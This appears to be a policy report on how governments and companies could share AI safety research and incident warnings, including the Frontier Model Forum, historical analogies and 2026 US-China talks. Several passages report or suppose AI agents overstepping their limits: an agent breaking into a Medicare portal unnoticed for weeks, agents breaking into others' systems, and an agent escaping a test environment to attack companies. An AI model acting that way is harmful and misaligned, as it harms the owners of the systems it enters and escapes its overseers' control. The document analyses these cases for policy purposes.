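Close allies such as the Five Eyes can exchange the most sensitive material soonest because they already have channels, but this arrangement excludes all other countries. The allies also need companies to report to them reliably, or they may have nothing to pass on. Australia's membership of the Five Eyes did not help it in the Medicare case.

### A forum run by companies

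Companies are often the first to discover a flaw in a model, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Under such an agreement, an engineer at one company can warn a competitor without first asking a government to arrange it.

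Outsiders have little evidence of how well the agreement works. The Forum does not seem to have published a count of warnings, or an example of a company fixing a flaw because a competitor reported it. Because the scheme is confidential, outsiders might see this little evidence whether members used it every day or hardly at all. The Forum could publish yearly totals without revealing any of the flaws.

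The Forum's membership is also incomplete. It lacks xAI and the leading Chinese developers, although TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described xAI in July 2026 as the only major frontier laboratory outside it. An agreement between companies also gives the public no right to a warning. OpenAI was a member throughout the Medicare affair, but its membership did not help Services Australia.

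In the same month Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful body. It would be modelled on Finra, an industry-funded private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would fund the new body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, companies would volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

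TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's plan within a day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that someone should test models but preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe ones. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A body backed by the US government would also hold the test results and could refuse to share them with foreign institutes.

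Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, argues in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies would have too much influence over how Hassabis's proposed body is run, organised and financed. She also argues that firms which profit from a product should not be alone in judging its risks. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. According to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026), he called it a red flag that Amodei wanted looser antitrust rules so that companies could work together on safety. Gomez competes with these companies, so he has his own interest here. But telling a rival about a flaw is very different from agreeing with it on when to release products, and a government could exempt only the first from antitrust law.

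### A joint laboratory

The most ambitious design is a laboratory that many countries own together. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who later founded AVERI, describes one version. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, calls it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries built together in the 1950s. A growing group of companies and countries would proceed in roughly this order:

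1. Design and build chips and data centres that are secure enough to stop even the most capable thieves from taking model weights.
2. Pool safety research and agree on a plan for building more capable systems.
3. Build those systems together, well beyond human intelligence.
4. Spread the benefits around the world, for example through weaker versions of the systems.

Security comes first because anything the group invented before it was secure might be stolen. Brundage's best argument is that a joint project far ahead of its rivals would have time for safety work, which a narrow lead does not allow, as Bostrom warned.

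He also considers dividing the laboratory's technical secrets so that no single employee knows them all, which would limit a leak. But this makes it harder for staff to work together and for outsiders to trust the project, so he suggests trying it on a small scale first. Another difficulty is that a country with a secret project of its own could use its vote to slow down the joint one. He therefore suggests letting randomly chosen people, who have no rival project to protect, make some of the decisions.

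Brundage is unsure whether the plan is right, and he doesn't resolve how to handle military uses or divide commercial rights. Governments would have to settle both before funding the plan. The comparison with CERN is also weak, because CERN publishes its results and does no military work. Its members can share nearly everything because particle physics gives them few reasons to keep secrets from one another.

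Much of the second step could happen without the third. Companies could try to break one another's safeguards, and outside scientists could study the inner workings of advanced models on site or through a restricted connection. Both would help safety research without requiring governments to merge the world's AI projects. Governments have also begun to fund research together on a much smaller scale. CityNews reports that Canada and Germany will invest up to $300 million in LawZero, a non-profit where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is trying to build a safer kind of AI. This joint funding does not give either country access to the other's secrets.

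### INTELSAT: sharing the service but not the rockets

In 1964 the United States and other countries, mostly its allies, set up INTELSAT to run the first global network of communications satellites. More than 60 countries eventually took part. Members shared the costs and profits, and engineers from richer countries taught others to build ground stations. Launches stayed under central control, because much of the technology for launching satellites can also be used to build long-range missiles. Votes depended largely on investment, and the American member started with about 61% of them.

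INTELSAT gave many poorer countries telephone and television links sooner and more cheaply than they would probably have got them otherwise. But other countries still wanted the protected technology. The Soviet Union organised a rival network, Intersputnik. American limits on launching a Franco-German satellite for commercial use helped persuade Europe to develop its own rocket, Ariane.

A modern equivalent would let countries use a powerful model, or tests of it, without receiving the weights. The comparison fails in two ways. First, a competitor can use an AI model's answers to train an imitation, whereas a television signal does not help anyone build a rocket. Second, the United States was several years ahead in communications satellites, so other countries had good reason to accept its terms. A country that can download an open-weight model only months behind the best has less reason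 to accept such terms.

### Nuclear accidents: a duty to warn

The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant noticed the radiation two days later. By September, governments working through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, had negotiated a convention on early notification. If an accident could send dangerous radiation across a border, the convention requires the country responsible to immediately tell the countries that may be affected what happened, where and when, either directly or through the IAEA. Each member names a contact who must be reachable at all times.

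Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, probably because the nuclear powers would not have joined otherwise. The IAEA also helps run a separate system through which regulators and plant operators learn from smaller events. Access to its reports is restricted, so contributors can be franker about their mistakes.

The duty to warn has not always worked. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Measurements pointed towards the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear plant there was the source, and no country reported an accident.

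Many AI incidents are even easier to hide. Other countries could tell from the cloud of ruthenium that something had happened, but nobody in Australia noticed OpenAI's agent. The company that causes an AI incident may be the only one that knows about it, so a treaty between governments would not help unless each government also made its companies report incidents. The convention's simplest rule, that every country has a contact who can always be reached, would still have been useful in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's warning sat in an inbox.

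### GISAID: data with conditions

GISAID, a database of virus genomes, began in 2008 after Indonesia objected to sending flu samples abroad to make vaccines it might not be able to afford. Users have to identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and try to collaborate with them. They may not pass the data on to anyone who has not accepted the terms. These conditions persuaded many laboratories to share data they might otherwise have withheld until they had published their own papers. By 2023 the database held more than 15 million coronavirus genomes.

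GISAID's weak point was the power of those who ran it. In March 2023 it suspended the accounts of scientists who had analysed genetic data from a market in Wuhan, saying they had broken its terms. The scientists denied this, and GISAID later restored their access. Other researchers had already complained that they could not tell who made such decisions or how to appeal. An AI platform should therefore publish its rules for suspending a member and let someone outside the management hear appeals.

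The comparison with GISAID fails for the most sensitive material. GISAID's conditions mainly protect contributors' credit, and a genome, unlike a secret test question, is still useful after thousands of people have seen it. Similar conditions would suit incident reports and anonymous records of misuse much better than tests of weapons knowledge.

### What governments wanted in late 2026

By autumn 2026 many governments wanted a wider arrangement than the Network but had not agreed on which one. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked companies to accept compulsory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents.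 They also proposed that UN members explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it initially. Only five of the Network's ten members were original signatories: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories therefore include many countries that frontier models could harm, but not the United States or China, which build most of them.

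Canada wanted a "technology stability board". Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister for AI, convened G20 ministers to discuss safety on 18 September and discussed the board with G7 colleagues four days later. The proposed board is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers in the world's financial system and makes recommendations but has no legal power. Prime Minister Mark Carney used to chair the Financial Stability Board, so he knows what such a body can do.

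Solomon said the new board would evaluate AI models before release. That goes well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, on which it is modelled, which does not inspect individual banks. The Financial Stability Board relies on national authorities that can demand information from banks, whereas most AI institutes cannot demand anything from developers. On 3 December Solomon called the new board urgent but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it would definitely go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

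Carney asked for less when he visited China in November. NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"* reports that he wanted cooperation to produce, "at a minimum", ways to monitor AI and shared lessons from incidents. He had discussed a framework with President Xi Jinping, but according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), Canada's official account of their meeting includes no mechanism or timetable.

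According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), Burnham wanted G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, during Britain's presidency. The compact would keep humans in control of AI systems, make developers report risks and incidents, let independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and ensure that the public benefits. The UK institute was due to publish draft technical standards before the G20's Miami summit in December 2026. El Balad reports that Carney welcomed the initiative.

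The details were still vague in early December. The government promised to set out its G20 priorities after Miami in a written answer of 27 November (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of reporting by Politico, quotes an unnamed senior figure favouring something close to a "coalition of the willing". According to the summary, Britain was expected to avoid any major move at Miami and start private talks instead. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board.

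American support looked unlikely. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump, speaking at the UN on 22 September, rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But the United States remained in the Network, so it had not rejected all technical cooperation. A G20 plan that asked countries to share test methods and incident warnings would therefore have a better chance of American support than one that created a regulator.

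The UN and China both want wider participation. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of an international institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He also invited experts from companies and AI institutes to work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which published its first short report on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian statement. The panel gives governments a common source of evidence, but a public report is unsuitable for secret test results. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Chinese officials presented it partly as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries. American companies would hesitate to give sensitive material to a body based in China, as Chinese companies would to one based in Washington.

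### A small club or a wide one?

The argument for a small club is that every new member is another possible source of leaks. Suppose ten institutes share detailed methods for testing what models know about pathogens. Each has a 1% chance of leaking them each year, and a leak would do 1,000 units of harm. An eleventh member with the same security would raise the chance of a leak by about 0.9 percentage points and the expected harm by about 9 units. If its chance of leaking were 5%, it would raise the expected harm by about 45 units, roughly as much as five members with a 1% chance. A club should therefore worry more about its members' security than about their number.

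The same example shows why people can agree about the risk and still disagree about membership. Suppose the careful applicant's help is worth 2 to the existing members, and the protection the methods provide is worth 15 to the applicant's own people. The total benefit of 17 is greater than the extra expected harm of 9, so admission does more good than harm overall. But if the existing members bear most of the harm and count only their own benefit, they will refuse. These numbers are invented, but a country without frontier companies is often in this position, because it has much to gain from membership and little to offer.

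The club could offer the eleventh country a summary instead. If a leak of the summary would do harm of only 100, sharing it would add about 0.9 to the expected harm. The existing members would gain overall as long as they still got most of the 2 in return.

CSIS suggested that new members should first show a minimum level of expertise. This would keep meetings productive, but some countries need to join to gain that expertise. *Safer together* suggests that neighbouring countries could share an institute, which would partly solve the problem. The European Union already represents many countries in the Network, and the African Union or ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, might do the same. Adan and colleagues also thought it could be wasteful for every country to build its own institute just to qualify.

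A better approach is to set separate conditions for each kind of material. Every country should be able to name a contact for urgent warnings, with no test of expertise, because the owner of a vulnerable server needs the warning whatever the country's expertise. Countries should be able to join a joint test if they can contribute something to it, such as fluent speakers of a language that the others can't check. Only the most sensitive results need a small group, and countries should qualify for it by passing a security inspection. Five Eyes members would have to pass it too, and countries outside the Five Eyes, such as Singapore or Japan, could join if they passed and the owner of the results agreed.

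This rule could also work for China, at least in the outer circle. Adan and colleagues suggested admitting the Chinese government as an associate, or particular universities and laboratories as observers. Either could help define incidents without seeing how the UK institute tests for weapons knowledge.

Members should agree on the penalty for a leak before one happens. If every leak led to expulsion, an institute that had lost a document would have a strong reason to hide the loss, and the others would keep using test questions that developers might already have seen. An institute that reports its own leak within a day should probably lose access to similar material until it has fixed the cause, and only an institute that conceals a leak should be expelled.

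## Can the United States and China share safety research while competing?

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, so an arrangement for sharing safety research that leaves out either country misses many of the systems most likely to cause harm. But each government wants to lead in AI, for military as well as commercial reasons. Supporters and opponents of sharing mostly agree that an accident in either country could be dangerous, but they disagree about whether helping a rival avoid one makes their own country safer.

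### Why a rival's accidents matter

An AI agent that escapes its developer's control in either country could attack servers in the other. Neither government can prevent this by regulating only its own companies. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, adds three other shared risks: the spread of dangerous biotechnology, crises that start when autonomous military systems fail, and accidents in AI systems on which the world economy depends.

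US and Chinese officials have both called for cooperation on AI risks. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that talks with China should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that President Xi Jinping asked for coordination against AI's safety risks, so that AI always remains under human control.

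A government that finds a foreign AI agent inside a power company's network has to guess whether somebody sent it, and could mistake an accident for an attack. The other government may honestly deny responsibility and still be wrong, because the agent's developer may not know what the agent has done. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal.

RAND also thinks that contact now could make cooperation possible later, because experts who get to know each other can build some trust before an emergency. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting. In January 2025, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how to design a reporting scheme.

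### Why helping a rival may backfire

Safety research can strengthen a rival, and RAND gives several examples. Training on human feedback can teach a model to respect freedom and equality, or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. A test of a model's hacking skill can be used to train models to hack better. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers because American export controls limit their supply of chips.

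Even a technique that only made systems safer could do harm if it led the rival to take more risks. RAND compares this to seatbelts and brakes that encourage people to drive faster. In a hypothetical case, China runs 10 systems that each have a 2% chance of a serious accident per year, so it should expect 0.2 accidents a year. If a shared technique halved the chance for each system but led China to run 30 of them, the expected number would rise to 0.3. Sharing reduces accidents only if the risk per system falls by a larger factor than the number of systems grows. The effect could be small in practice, because commercial pressure already pushes companies in both countries to release systems quickly.

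RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, especially if progress speeds up. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

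Contact also creates opportunities for espionage. At a meeting on testing methods, each side learns who the other's experts are, which helps an intelligence service decide whom to recruit. Experts' questions can also reveal which weaknesses in their own country's systems worry them.

The remaining objection is that promises are hard to check. Neither American nor Chinese officials can see whether a laboratory in the other country has kept a promise not to release a dangerous model. This objection is serious for agreements about how countries behave but weaker for sharing research, because the recipient of a technique can test it. The recipient can't tell what the other side has held back, though, so a country that shares its best methods may get only mediocre ones in return.

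RAND takes a middle position, suggesting that the "safer bet" may be for the United States to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk management protocols and incident reporting. The two countries could also discuss how to run an AI institute and where to set "red lines", the levels of dangerous ability or behaviour that should cause greater concern. RAND admits that managing risks better could encourage China to use AI more boldly, but these talks would generally not reveal the most sensitive technical details.

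RAND's position is more cautious than that of Bucknall and colleagues, who would also have rivals work together on verification. It is safer in the short run, but it doesn't make promises easier to check. Two countries that discuss only protocols will have good definitions of a dangerous model but no way to find out whether the other has built one.

### What the history of nuclear locks suggests

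In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined why a country sometimes helps a rival secure its nuclear weapons and sometimes refuses, even when helping would make both safer. He studied the sharing of technology such as permissive action links, which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorised use. He argues that the decision depends partly on how complicated the technology is. A country can share a simple technology by describing it, but sharing a complicated one requires engineers from both countries to work together closely, which may expose secrets about their weapons.

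Ding compares American decisions about sharing nuclear safety technology with several countries. The early locks on nuclear weapons worked on a simple principle, which John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described in a public speech in Michigan in December 1962, so Soviet engineers could design their own version without seeing an American weapon.

By the 1990s the locks had become much more sophisticated and were part of the weapon's electronics. The Clinton administration decided against sharing them with China because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent nearly $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons, but it did not share the locks. Some Pakistanis also distrusted the locks, because an American device might contain a hidden switch that disabled the weapon. RAND also mentions an American worry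 that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness.

The United States helped Russia with complicated security technology after the Soviet Union collapsed. By then, scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories had begun to visit each other and work together. RAND credits earlier contact for the success with the Soviet Union and says that a lack of contact hindered similar efforts with China and Pakistan.

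The pattern fits Ding's explanation, but a handful of decisions by one country can't prove it. Politics changed along with the technology. Russia in the 1990s needed American money and was no longer an enemy, so it might have received help even without the earlier visits. Complexity is probably better at explaining how a country can share a technology than whether it wants to.

Some AI safety methods resemble the early locks and others the later ones. Nobody seems to have tested Ding's distinction on AI, so the answers in the table are rough judgements.

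| AI safety method | Is a description enough? | What closer help could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Giving agents in training stored web pages instead of live internet access | Yes | Very little |
| Requiring two people to approve any copying of model weights | Yes | How a company protects its computers |
| Agreeing what counts as a serious incident | Yes | Very little |
| Blocking questions about biological weapons | Only the general idea | The dangerous examples that developers use to train the filter |
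| Testing for abilities that a model hides | Partly | Elicitation methods and secret test questions |
| Reading a model's activations for signs of deception | Partly | The model's design and internals |
| Building chips that prove what they have been used for | No | Details of the chip's design |

The methods at the top can be worth sharing even if they look obvious. OpenAI began using stored web pages only after its agents had broken into other people's systems, and another company could adopt the same precaution after reading one sentence about it.

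The comparison between AI and nuclear locks is imperfect because developers can copy software. A lock inside a warhead had to fit that warhead, but if a complicated testing tool works on any model, its authors can put the code online and a Chinese laboratory can use it without meeting them. The AI methods most like the later locks are therefore those that engineers must adapt to a secret model or chip, and these are the ones that would require Americans and Chinese to work side by side.

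### When rivals let each other's scientists in

Enemies have worked closely on technical problems before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately enough from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, first in Nevada in August and then in Soviet Kazakhstan in September. The Americans ran a cable down a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from one end, and they calculated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened.

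The two governments had agreed on the measurement beforehand, and they limited the equipment so that it wouldn't reveal the design of the bomb. Both ratified the treaty in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control. But relations were already improving under Mikhail Gorbachev, which must have made the experiment much easier to arrange.

An AI version would be a test that gives both sides one agreed number and nothing else, such as a score from a secure enclave. This would be harder than the nuclear scientists' task, because each bomb exploded once and had one yield, while a model's score depends heavily on how testers draw out its abilities. The two sides would first have to agree how hard the testers should try.

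Contact between American and Chinese nuclear scientists ended less happily. Hecker (2026), who ran Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997, recounts the history in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. A delegation of 12 Chinese scientists toured the laboratory in July 1978. The hosts kept them away from secret work and showed them research on subjects such as nuclear physics and fusion.

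The Americans did not always know whom they were dealing with. At a banquet in Washington in January 1979, the laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, told a Chinese physicist he knew as K.C. Wang that he was interested in "defense science". Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's atomic bomb. People who fear espionage worry about encounters like this.

But the Americans gained from that conversation too. It led to an invitation to China. Agnew, who had since left the laboratory, later became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site. He walked through the tunnels, picked up some rock samples with his hosts' permission and gave them to Los Alamos. American scientists wanted to know how well the local rock carried shock waves, which would help them estimate the size of Chinese tests from far away.

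Hecker rejects the common American view that China's nuclear weapons programme succeeded mainly through theft. China exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, after the Soviet Union stopped helping it and before scientific contact with the United States resumed. He thinks China would have been less successful if it had kept relying on Soviet help. In his view, later cooperation with the United States gave China a modern system of nuclear regulation, improved the security of its nuclear materials and helped make it a responsible nuclear state.

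American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a formal exchange in the mid-1990s, covering arms control and ways to guard nuclear material. It collapsed in 1999, when a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. That December, the authorities arrested Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, and jailed him for nine months. He then pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. Some cooperation on nuclear security resumed later, and in 2016 the two countries opened a training centre near Beijing.

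Hecker's history is good evidence that a country can learn safety practices from a rival, and that withholding help may not stop a determined one. It is weaker evidence that the exchanges were worth the risk, because Hecker was part of this world himself and China might have adopted better nuclear regulation anyway as it opened up to other countries. He also notes that China is now moving towards being a near-equal of the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons. The end of the exchange suggests that in AI, too, a suspicion of spying can stop a programme long before anyone has established how much damage any spying did.

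### What researchers already share

American and Chinese researchers already collaborate without waiting for their governments. According to Bucknall and colleagues, they write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, including papers on AI safety. China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner since 2017, when it overtook Britain.

These figures only rank foreign partners and don't measure the importance of the work. American researchers write a large majority of their AI safety papers without any foreign co-author. The count also leaves out 2023 and 2024, when governments began to treat AI safety as a diplomatic issue, because the data for those years were incomplete. A paper with co-authors in both China and Britain counts once for each country.

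Companies have also collaborated between the two countries. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which benefited the whole field by making it practical to train models with many more layers. Bucknall and colleagues add that American joint ventures considerably boosted China's technology industry, so people who worry about helping a rival can cite the same history.

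The two governments had much less contact. Their presidents did not discuss AI at a meeting until 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 specifically to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement stated each side's intentions but did not involve sharing research.

Academic cooperation seems able to survive poor relations between governments. This is probably because the researchers intend to publish their results, so the rival country would see them anyway and export law mostly doesn't restrict them. Cooperation can't easily extend to unreleased models, secret tests or recent incidents, because the people involved would need permission to share what they have.

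### What the two governments agreed in 2026

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng before a summit between the presidents. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers, and expected senior officials to meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on the economy and trade.

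Late on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a communication channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, but China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. By 28 September, China had described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

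In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent went further and said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge. Such an exchange would be the part of the agreement closest to sharing research. But this was an American official's expectation, and the Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting described here do not mention an exchange of testing practices.

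On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued its new rule on the remote use of advanced chips. The rule took effect three days later, the day the presidents met again. Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* adds that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter.

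The presidents still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, both sides promised to cooperate more on AI, and Xi asked for better communication about its safety risks. Xinhua's official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says they also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries, which covers far more than AI.

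Trump told reporters that some minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When they asked what those might be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz). On the same day he rejected global regulation of AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). These positions are compatible, since two countries can warn each other about accidents without accepting a common regulator.

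Bessent announced the most specific result the day after the meeting, saying that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He spoke of "any military decisions" at one point and of "major military actions" at another, which would cover far fewer decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Xi's public remark about human control did not single out the military.

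As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the AI dialogue had held its promised meeting, though officials may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without publishing anything. Work on trade has been more public. *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026) reports that officials met on 23 and 24 November under a board that the two presidents had agreed to create in May. The board has a working group on farming. The AI dialogue might get another push at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the presidents expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026.

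The events of November suggest that the two governments can discuss AI safety during a dispute over chips, but do not show that either would give the other anything valuable. A government gives up little by promising to talk, so it can do so in the same week as it tightens export controls.

### What the incident channel still lacks

An incident channel is an agreed line through which one government warns another of a serious event involving an AI system. The United States and China have agreed to create one, but many of the details needed to make it work are not public.

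Neither country has published a definition of an incident, and Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel. If an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers, a warning seems obviously necessary. The need is less clear if the agent tries and fails, if criminals in a third country use an American model for the attack, or if a company finds during a test that its model could carry out such an attack. A narrow definition would exclude early signs of trouble, but a broad one would make officials reveal so much about their country's models that they might stop using the channel.

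The governments also haven't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staffing matters because ministers may refuse to talk in a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. A line between technical staff who already know each other might work better than one that needs a minister's approval, but someone with authority would still have to be available at any hour.

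Neither government has announced a requirement that companies report incidents to it so that it can warn the other. Without one, a government may not know that an incident has happened. China may have an advantage because its regulations already included incident reporting. But a duty to report to Chinese officials doesn't require anyone to inform the United States, and rules written for public services may not cover an agent that escapes during training.

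CAISI tests frontier models for the American government, but it is unclear who its Chinese counterpart would be. In January 2025 RAND wrote that China had no official national equivalent, though several Chinese institutions did similar work. Since then China has set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together universities and research bodies. It represents China in discussions abroad, but it does not seem to test companies' unreleased models for the government, as CAISI does. An American tester who wanted to check a technical detail might therefore have to ask several organisations, none of which could speak for the developer.

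Part of the difficulty may be that neither of the officials who negotiated the channel leads a technical body. Bessent runs the Treasury, and his talks with He Lifeng were mainly about trade. They were well placed to reach a deal quickly, and their staff could agree on how to make contact, but they would need model testers to decide what information to pass on.

### Why a warning line does not share research

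A useful warning can be short. One government might tell the other that an agent has escaped from a company's test environment, that it is breaking into shipping companies through a particular flaw, and that blocking certain internet addresses will slow it down. The recipient can act on this within the hour without knowing how the company trained the model, why the agent escaped or how the company noticed.

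To prevent another escape, researchers need those missing details: the agent's transcript, the settings of the test environment and an account of which safeguards failed. They would also want to repeat the test on other models. A rival could learn from the transcript how to build a better hacking agent, so a government may refuse to send it even if it sent the warning within minutes.

The two kinds of sharing also happen at different times. A country that uses the channel only in emergencies might go years without teaching its partner anything about AI safety. An exchange of research has to continue when nothing has gone wrong, so someone has to pay for it and defend it against accusations of helping the enemy. The nuclear laboratories' exchange ended because nobody managed to fund and defend it in 1999.

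A warning can still lead to research. Once the danger has passed, the two sides could write a short joint account of what happened, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They could also start comparing the testing practices that Bessent mentioned by running the same public test on one American and one Chinese open-weight model. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model, and both would find out whether their testers can explain a difference in scores.
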